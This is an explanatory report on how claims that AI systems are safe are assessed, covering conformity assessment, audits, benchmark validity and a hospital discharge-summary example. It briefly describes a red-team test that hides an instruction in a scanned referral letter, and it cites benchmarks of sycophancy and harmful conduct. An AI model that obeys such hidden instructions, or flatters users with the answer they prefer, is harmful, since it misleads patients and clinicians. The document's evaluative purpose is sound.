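# How claims that AI systems are safe and responsible are assessed

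## What is being claimed when an AI system is called safe?

AI safety assessment means checking claims that an AI system will not cause a given kind of harm. Developers make such claims about the models they train, vendors about the products they build on those models, and governments about the systems they buy or permit. Testing firms and certification companies that check these claims follow the tradition of conformity assessment, which developed around manufactured goods and has formal rules on who may assess what. Government institutes and a few research organisations look for dangerous abilities in the most capable models. This practice, called frontier evaluation, is much newer and has few such rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

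A safety claim states that a named system, used in a stated way, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Without these details, the word "safe" gives an assessor nothing to check. For example, a vendor might tell a hospital that version 3 of its software leaves a harmful medication error in fewer than one discharge summary in a thousand when used on adult surgical wards where a doctor reviews every draft. The criterion is the part of the claim that a result can meet or miss, here fewer than one summary in a thousand, along with a rule for what counts as a harmful medication error. The evidence is any observation that bears on the criterion, such as a count of errors in several thousand reviewed summaries.

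Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. (A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. The two figures are equal.) The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The office announced a settlement with disclosure requirements on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The settlement was not financial, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate.

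Even if a figure of that kind is accurate, a buyer cannot tell whether it is a rate per summary or per statement. A hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year should see at most one severe error every two years if the rate is per summary, but up to ten a year if it is per statement and each summary holds twenty statements.

### Four documents about one assistant

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI assistant to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient and the family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next. The assistant is an application that one company, the vendor, has built on a general-purpose language model from another company, the developer. The vendor gives the hospital four documents.

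| Document | Who issued it | What it examines | What the hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model's developer | The model | How the assistant performs on real patient records |
| Test report | A testing firm | The assistant, in the set-up the firm tested | Whether its own set-up, patients and staff are similar |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification company | The vendor's organisation | How often a summary is wrong |
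| Risk report | The model's developer | The developer's models and its safeguards against severe harm | Whether ordinary clinical errors are rare |

Assessors call the thing they examine the object of assessment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC/TR 17894), defines it as the "entity to which specified requirements apply". The entity can be a product, process, set of data, person, organisation or claim. Much confusion about AI safety comes from treating evidence about one object as evidence about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part, such as a model tested in isolation, as the whole.

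A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The scorer is the person, program or language model that decides whether each answer is acceptable, together with its instructions. The choice of scorer can change the score substantially. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models check the same 50 discharge summaries against a list of 46 questions about what a good summary contains. The average completeness of the summaries ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%, depending on which model did the checking.

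The best of those scorers agreed only moderately with clinicians, at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of language models did better, reaching 0.81 against a panel of seven physicians, while a single physician reached 0.67. Clinicians had already listed the key facts for that jury to look for, and this narrower task may explain part of the difference. A score also has to measure what it is named after, which is called construct validity. A model could score well on medical knowledge and still write poor summaries.

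The test report gets closer to the hospital's question because it covers the assistant itself. A real trial shows how much the system tested can still differ from the system in use. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a summary-writing tool at the university hospital in Groningen. Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic chose the model, which the hospital could not change, and kept secret the exact wording of the prompt, the standing instructions to the model. Eight clinicians, two to each case, compared 292 of the tool's summaries with the ones physicians had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which.

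The two sets of summaries tied on total quality, with a median of 14 points out of 15. But both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the tool's in only 85.3%. A vendor could truthfully quote the tie while a sceptic quoted the gap, so the criterion needs to be settled before the results come in. The researchers also left out six of the 300 cases, in which the tool had failed to produce a summary. That is reasonable in a study of writing quality, but such failures would matter on a ward.

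The largest difference from practice was that the researchers switched off editing so they could measure the tool's raw output. In routine use, doctors at Groningen must review and edit each draft, so the summary that reaches a patient depends on both the model and the doctor, who can also make mistakes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians signed off 58 drafts by a language model. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught six of its 22 wrong expansions of medical abbreviations.

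The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any final record. Still, the pattern is plausible, because someone who knows the patient is more likely to notice an invented event than a wrong word in an otherwise accurate sentence. Physicians who tried a chart-summary tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reported an error of the second kind, in which a summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". What matters to the hospital is how the assistant and the doctors who check it perform together, so a report on the assistant alone is incomplete.

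The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the vendor rather than its product. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. There is a good reason to assess the company, which is that software cannot be tested exhaustively. For this reason, according to CEN-CENELEC, Europe's notified bodies (the organisations that states designate to assess regulated products) expected manufacturers of medical software to submit their whole quality system for assessment under the older medical device directives. Evidence of careful development and of monitoring after sale has to cover what the tests miss. This evidence makes a low error rate more believable, but it does not show what the rate is.

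Many hospital purchases of this kind may also fall outside the rules that require such assessment. CEN-CENELEC note that most medical devices containing software now need assessment by a notified body. But Mehri and colleagues classify the Groningen tool as documentation support, which, on their reading of current European rules, is not a medical device.

Developers' risk reports concentrate on severe harms, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer networks. They mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is within a year of the state of the art. A model can therefore be at the frontier when a vendor builds a product on it but well behind by the time a hospital finishes buying that product.

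A report of this kind has some value to the hospital, since weaknesses in a model pass into everything built on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. But a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb can still get a drug dose wrong, and they also say that high-risk settings need their own assessment of how the system behaves there.

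### Who did the assessing

Who wrote each document matters as much as what it assesses. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary from which CEN-CENELEC take their definitions, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. A first-party assessment is carried out by the provider, as with the developer's benchmark score and risk report. A second-party assessment is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the object, and the Groningen trial is a fair example. A third-party assessment is carried out by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

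The testing firm's report may be a first-party assessment, even though the firm is separate from the vendor. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party assessment. Because the definition depends on control, a fee from the vendor does not by itself make the report first-party. The hospital would want to know who picked the test cases, who set the pass mark, and whether the vendor could have withheld a bad result.

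Tools can also blur the line. WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI 'judge' to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026) carries the University of Wisconsin health system's announcement of a free tool for scoring patient summaries. Epic's staff helped build and test it. A hospital that used it on Epic's own summaries would be making a second-party assessment with a tool that the supplier helped build. The hospital would have reason to check the tool's scores against its own clinicians' judgments, although Epic's involvement is not evidence of bias.

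The two traditions classify government bodies differently. ISO/IEC treat regulators as second parties because regulators represent users' interests, whereas Brundage and colleagues count tests by British and American government institutes as third-party assessment. Writing about AI commonly follows the broader usage, in which a third party is any body that neither supplies the system nor buys it.

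### What the assessors did

*Testing* determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, such as running 300 patient records through the assistant and counting the omissions. *Inspection* leaves more room for professional judgement. For example, a senior physician reads the summaries and decides whether they meet a requirement, which may be as general as "fit for handover". An *audit* gathers information about the object and evaluates how far it fulfils requirements defined beforehand, such as those in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. Auditors usually examine organisations, but they can also audit products.

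*Red teaming* is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team might hide an instruction in a scanned referral letter to see whether the assistant follows it. If it does, the team has shown that this failure is possible but has learned very little about how often it will happen on the wards. Red teaming and tests on ordinary records therefore cannot replace each other.

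ISO/IEC also distinguish *verification* from *validation*, which most people use interchangeably. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, for example that the assistant made errors in 2% of last year's test cases. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for example that the assistant will do as well in a particular hospital. Vendors can usually offer verification, but a buyer needs validation for its own intended use.

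When a provider states, after an examination, that its own product meets the requirements, ISO/IEC call this a *declaration*. *Certification* is the same statement from a third party, normally against a published standard. Neither is a legal guarantee. Conformity assessment is by definition a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, so the value of either statement depends on those requirements, which can be strict, vague or irrelevant.

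*Accreditation* is a formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. Its object is the assessor, which none of the hospital's four documents examines. CEN-CENELEC arrange the whole structure in five levels, numbered from the top down. For the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate they run as follows:

- Level 5 is the vendor's management system and the standard it has to meet.
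- Level 4 holds the special rules for certifying that kind of object, here ISO/IEC 42006.
- Level 3 holds the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind.
- Level 2 is accreditation, where an accreditation body checks the certifier's competence.
- Level 1 holds the rules for the accreditation body itself.

If a company issues a certificate without being accredited for this work, readers have only its own word that it is competent. There is no settled system for accrediting evaluators of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose creating an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors".

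### Why buyers cannot compare

A hospital choosing between several vendors also has trouble comparing their products. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compares buying an AI product with buying a car. The car buyer can look up charging speed and other figures on performance, safety and convenience. Regulators or product-testing organisations have measured these independently, and they go beyond what the law requires. Such figures are scarce for AI products, and those that exist mostly describe the model rather than the whole product, so purchasing departments are left weighing "little more than marketing prose". They also struggle to write quality requirements into their tenders because there is no widely agreed measure to cite.

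Published studies do not yet fill the gap because each measures something different. The Groningen reviewers said whether they would trust a summary. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a London study of 1,294 hospital stays, in which doctors said they would sign off 92% of the AI's summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with only minor changes. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* counted errors in ward-round records for poisoning patients and found 2.31 per record from GPT-5.1 and 1.38 from physicians, with omissions making up most of the difference. The AI did better than clinicians in London and worse on the poisoning ward, while in Groningen its summaries were rated equal in quality but trusted less. The models, the tasks, the doctors the AI was compared with and the questions put to reviewers all differed, so a buyer cannot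 tell which of these produced the different results.

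## Can safety and responsibility be defined so that they can be measured?

Safety engineers had a working definition of safety long before generative AI products existed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm covers injury and damage to property, the environment or people's health.

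ISO/IEC define a product as safe when its remaining risk is at a level that society accepts in the given context. They assume that every product carries some hazard, so a product can meet this definition and still hurt someone. They advise against using "safe" as an unqualified adjective because readers may take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

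Evidence can show, at least in principle, how probable and how severe a harm is, but not how much risk people should tolerate. ISO/IEC tie the tolerable level to society's current values, the purpose of the product and the cost of reducing risk, and want it reviewed when new technology makes improvements affordable. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on energy storage in an online electrical vocabulary, says intolerable risk should be "defined case by case". A regulator, a buyer or the public therefore has to set the limit for the risk an assessor measures.

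ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into people's exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is also considering a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home. Say that 6 answers in 1,000 contain dangerous advice, that patients act on one in ten of those, and that one in twenty patients who act is seriously harmed. The risk is then 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 3 serious harms per 100,000 answers. Testing the chatbot's answers can provide only the first of these figures. The others depend on the patients, what else they read and whether anyone steps in.

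### What "responsible" adds

Companies often claim that their AI is responsible as well as safe. "Responsible" has no settled definition, but two official lists show roughly what it covers.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards agency's guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of what NIST calls trustworthy AI. Such a system is safe; valid and reliable; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias under control.

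AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), produced with a Singapore government agency, has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being".

The lists overlap heavily, and the Singapore framework uses the engineers' idea that safety means reducing risk to a tolerable level. But the lists mix properties of a system's outputs, consequences for people when the system is in use, and the conduct of the organisation behind it. The table sorts the entries by which of these they mainly emphasise.

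| Kind | NIST characteristics | AI Verify principles | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of outputs | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable | Explainability; reproducibility; robustness | Test the system |
| Consequences in use | Safe; fair | Safety; fairness; inclusive growth and well-being | Run trials with users, or monitor the system after release |
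| Conduct of the organisation | Accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced | Transparency; security; data governance; accountability; human agency and oversight | Audit |

Outputs are the easiest to test, because an assessor can question the system before release and count the answers that break a rule. Measuring consequences requires people who use the system. Only an audit can assess the company's conduct, because prompts cannot reveal whether the company has named someone to be accountable for the system's failures.

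Several entries fit more than one row. Security appears in two because a tester can try to attack a system, while AI Verify's security checks all require documents. A tester can compare a system's error rates across ethnic groups before release, but NIST points out that a system with somewhat balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, which is a consequence in use. Human oversight also fits more than one row. An auditor can confirm that a company has assigned someone to review a model's drafts, but measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires a trial such as the one in the children's emergency department.

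AI Verify consists mostly of checks on conduct, although its title describes it as a testing framework. The safety principle has 17 checks. One calls for results from technical tools, such as benchmark and red-teaming scores, and the other 16 call for documents, some of which record tests. Across all eleven principles, only five checks call for results from technical tools, and three of those apply to generative AI. A company could therefore complete almost the whole checklist truthfully without learning how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. The safety test has no fixed pass mark, so people such as the system's owner, the product manager or the risk team decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use.

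NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It warns that improving one characteristic can make another worse, as when a technique that protects privacy lowers accuracy. Politics can also change the list of concerns. According to a notice in the online version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST is revising the framework partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

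### From a phrase to a number

Even a property of outputs is hard to measure if its name is vague. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem to one that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Nobody can observe democracy or ideology directly, and people dispute what the words mean. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

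- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a phrase.
- The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that ties the phrase to things an observer can detect.
- The *instrument* is the procedure for detecting them, including the scorers, their instructions and the rule for combining their marks.
- The *measurement* is the number that results when someone applies the instrument to a set of data.

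One example is the claim that the hospital's chatbot "does not give dangerous medical advice". At the level of the background concept, almost everyone would count recommending a fatal dose as dangerous, but people may disagree about an answer that suits most adults but harms those with kidney disease, needless advice to rush to hospital, or a refusal to answer. Emergency physicians may draw the line in a different place from family doctors because they see patients who waited too long, while family doctors see patients who worry too much.

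To systematise the concept, the hospital has to choose among these meanings. It might call an answer dangerous if an adult who followed it would run a clearly higher risk of death, lasting injury or emergency admission than one who followed national clinical guidelines. It then needs indicators, which are variables that an observer can record. There might be three:

- The answer recommends a drug or dose that the guidelines rule out for the patient described.
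- The answer does not send the patient to urgent care when the guidelines require it.
- The answer tells the patient to stop a prescribed treatment against the guidelines.

An answer with at least one of these faults counts as dangerous. This definition excludes needless alarm, treats the guidelines as correct, and gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a less serious delay. Another hospital could reasonably choose differently on all three points.

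Seemingly technical decisions about how to mark the answers can change the result a great deal. The hospital could have doctors, pharmacists or a language model mark them. It needs written instructions with examples and counterexamples, a pilot to expose ambiguities, and a rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose two doctors mark 1,000 answers, agree that 4 are dangerous and disagree about 10. The rate of dangerous answers is 0.4% if both doctors must judge an answer dangerous for it to count, and 1.4% if one is enough. If a third doctor settles the disagreements and finds 2 of the 10 dangerous, the rate is 0.6%.

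The hospital also has to choose which questions to use in the measurement, and this choice determines what the resulting rate describes. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use from adversarial use, in which someone tries to make the system fail. A rate from a random sample of patients' questions describes typical use at that hospital, as long as that use stays much the same. A rate from questions designed to trip up the chatbot may help engineers fix it, but it doesn't describe typical use, because patients will seldom ask such questions.

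A chatbot that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample. The hospital could borrow questions from another chatbot's records, but what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last answer. Researchers increasingly simulate users instead, and must then show that the simulated users behave like real ones. Even with a sound figure of 0.6%, the hospital must decide whether that is low enough.

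Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of whether a true generalisation about a social group counts as one. Small decisions about definitions also matter. Anyone who measures how often a model repeats its training data must decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether 50 are needed, and that choice affects disputes over privacy and copyright.

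An explicit definition also lets outsiders join the debate about what should be measured. Without reading any scoring code, a patients' group could object that the hospital's indicators leave out needless alarm.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement, reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. NIST uses the word in an engineering sense, to mean a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A chatbot can be unreliable in NIST's sense even when the test that exposes its failures is reliable as a measurement.

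Results can vary because a model answers the same question differently each time, because scorers disagree, or because another sample of questions would have been easier. AI Verify includes a check for variation in a model's answers. The company runs the same input several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts.

Even experts can disagree widely when scoring the same material. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks using a shared list of questions, and 46 of the articles were reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which resembles Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement at 1/*k* for a question with *k* possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that the two reviews matched about 76% of the time.

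A reliable test can still lack construct validity. A scorer that marks every answer without the words "see a doctor" as dangerous would give the same result every time, but it would only detect a stock phrase. Poor reliability also makes validity hard to demonstrate. In classical test theory, random error limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation cannot exceed √0.4, or about 0.63, even if the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated.

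No single result establishes construct validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence:

- *Content evidence* concerns coverage. The definition and the test should take in the important parts of the concept and leave out everything else. A test of medical advice with no questions about drug interactions would fall short, and so would a scoring program with a bug that drops one indicator from the total.
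- *Convergent evidence* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. The hospital could compare its scores with those from an established method of reviewing advice given by telephone nurses.
- *Discriminant evidence* is a lack of close agreement with measures of different things. If several chatbots came out in the same order for safety as for politeness, the doctors might be rewarding good manners.
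- *Predictive evidence* is success in forecasting something outside the test, such as emergency visits by patients who used the chatbot.

Convergent evidence is hard to get for AI because it requires a measure that has already been validated. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have been. When two unvalidated tests disagree, one of them may be faulty, or they may use different but defensible definitions. Predictive evidence bears most directly on a safety claim, but much of it becomes available only after people start using the system.

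Wallach and colleagues also ask what a measurement leads people to do. The hospital's definition of dangerous advice doesn't include needless alarm. A vendor could therefore improve its chatbot's score by having it send almost everyone to the emergency department, even though this would make the service worse for patients and hospital staff.

### One trait or a composite

The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on what the score represents. Some scores represent a single underlying trait that causes the results. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to do well on most items in a vocabulary test, so the items correlate and dropping one changes little. Other scores are composite indexes, whose parts together define the concept. Those parts need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the index means.

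The Apgar score for newborn babies is a composite. A midwife or doctor rates the baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, each from 0 to 2, usually at one and five minutes after birth, and adds the ratings for a total out of 10. The signs often weaken together, because a shortage of oxygen can affect all of them, but the score does not depend on this. Each sign is included because it matters to the baby's condition, so leaving out breathing would change what the score measures.

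A total can also hide the most urgent fact. In principle, a baby who is not breathing but gets full marks for everything else scores 8, despite needing help at once. A baby who loses one point for bluish hands and feet and another for weak reflexes also scores 8.

Safety is usually a composite too. A chatbot that recommends wrong doses does not necessarily leak medical records or insult its users. Bean and colleagues found that about 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed treated their subject as a composite and about 37% as a single whole. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlation between those parts does not by itself make a benchmark invalid. Content evidence, which shows whether the benchmark covers all the parts, matters more because the other parts cannot make up for a missing one.

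Measuring overall safety also requires deciding how to combine scores for different harms. Suppose system A scores 95 out of 100 for safety on four kinds of harm and 60 on a fifth, while system B scores 85 on all five. A has the higher average, 88 to 85. But NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and B has the higher minimum score, 85 to 60. A safety claim about one stated risk avoids this problem, although a buyer will then need several such claims.

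### Is safety a property of the model?

All of this assumes that the system itself has properties to measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor partly dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at the model alone, because harm depends on who uses it and where.

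Their clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm comes from the page or attachment, which the model never sees. To make sure that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

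Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to legitimate researchers. They also argued that the relevant information was easy to find online and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. This factual judgement from early 2024 needs fresh evidence because models have become far more capable since then, but the phishing argument does not depend on it.

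The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions even there. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but later withdrew it because a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has agreed. The argument does not cover overreliance on flawed medical advice, and the essay accepts that studying models makes sense for such harms.

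The main argument therefore does not apply to the hospital's chatbot, but the harm the chatbot causes still depends on its setting. If a pharmacist read every answer and stopped nine in ten of the dangerous ones, the same model would cause 3 serious harms per million answers instead of 30.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. That is sensible advice about where to intervene, but assessors also need to know what to measure. For measurement, a better reply is to accept that safety depends on context and write the context into the claim. The hospital's vendor could claim that version 3 of the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, as defined above, to fewer than one in 1,000 questions from adults discharged from surgical wards. An assessor can check the version,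 use statistics to calculate how many questions are needed to support such a rate, and sample that many from those patients.

Engineers already assess safety for particular uses. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety is work that looks beyond any particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make bombs. Singapore's testing programme takes the downstream approach, covering applications but not the models underneath them (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025).

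This reply limits which safety claims can be tested. A result for surgical patients at one hospital does not automatically apply to children, to another hospital or to the next version of the model. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must re-examine the validity of an instrument whenever they use it in a new context. The unqualified claim "this model is safe" remains untestable, which is a problem for developers of general-purpose models, who cannot list everything that customers will do with them.

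Malicious use is even harder to cover with a limited claim. ISO/IEC require standard-writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the supplier did not intend but which follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A patient who asks the chatbot about a child's fever is an easy case, because a tester can add such questions. Fraud is also predictable, but nobody can draw a random sample of future criminals, and they will change their methods when a defence blocks them.

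Two narrower kinds of claim can still be tested. The first is about marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing. This is the additional harm that people can do with the model, compared with what they could do with existing models and other tools. The second is about what the model is able to do. If skilled testers cannot get a model to carry out a dangerous task, that finding should hold across many settings, although new tools or further training could overturn it.

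## Do safety benchmarks measure what they are named after?

Developers usually back their safety claims with scores on benchmarks that have names such as "bias", "privacy" or "refusal". The people who build benchmarks often do little to check that the name fits. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 78% defined what the benchmark should measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. About 53% of the articles gave some evidence of validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

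The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own, and practices may have changed since. A poorly documented benchmark may still measure what it is named after. To check, researchers have to run many models through many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together.

### Comparing rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is the usual measure of how closely two tests agree on the order of the chatbots they rank. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For example, one test of whether chatbots help with fraud might rank five of them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a second might rank the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks and *n* is the number of chatbots. Here four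 chatbots differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Only the order counts, so a strict test and a lenient one can produce very different scores and still have a ρ of 1.

Two tests can agree because they share a method rather than because they measure the same thing. If both are multiple-choice, for instance, models that handle multiple-choice questions well may score higher on both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to separate these explanations. It treats every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the tester wants to measure, and a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every result with every other.

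The table below uses invented figures to show how the idea applies to AI. The traits are resistance to helping with fraud and to leaking private information. One benchmark is a multiple-choice quiz, and in the other a language model judges free-text answers.

| | Quiz: fraud | Quiz: privacy | Judged: fraud | Judged: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: fraud | (0.90) | | | |
| Quiz: privacy | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
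| Judged: fraud | 0.70 | 0.20 | (0.92) | |
| Judged: privacy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets come from running the same test twice, so they show reliability. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. They set four requirements:

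- Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate well above zero.
- That correlation should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither trait nor method.
- It should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses.

Fraud meets the first three. Its two measures correlate at 0.70, against 0.20 and 0.25 for pairs with nothing in common and 0.40 and 0.50 for pairs that share only a benchmark. Privacy fails the third, because its two measures correlate at only 0.30. A model's rank for privacy therefore depends more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. (The fourth requirement needs at least three traits.)

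The third requirement is hard to meet in psychology too. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests of individual differences failed it. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Failing the requirement is common, but it is still a problem for people who use a benchmark. Psychologists continue to revise the framework. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes an extended version because the statistical models later built on it can fail to reach a solution or to separate traits clearly from methods.

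### Safety and general ability

An early worry was that safety benchmarks might only measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They put each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, on a common scale. They then combined the twelve scores into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they correlated it with each safety benchmark, whose scores they had arranged so that higher always meant safer.

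| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The tests of general ability correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like tests of general ability too. More capable models did worse on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior don't necessarily do so. They warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations.

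The formula used to score a benchmark can determine what it measures. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which correlated with plain accuracy at 0.96. Another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who compares models' Brier scores is mostly comparing their accuracy.

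"Safetywashing" is the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and credit its safety research. The charge of safetywashing is a fair objection to that claim but a weaker objection to the benchmark, since a hospital benefits from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods whatever the cause. A correlation between two tests' scores across models also cannot prove that the tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

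### Benchmarks that share a name

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues asked whether benchmarks for the same concept agree with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models included closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and open ones with up to 685 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the benchmarks under labels such as "reasoning" or "bias", according to what each benchmark's creators said it measured.

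They dropped four benchmarks because the best models barely outscored the median one, and four more because the required answer format distorted the rankings. One of these was bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles. The instructions called for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

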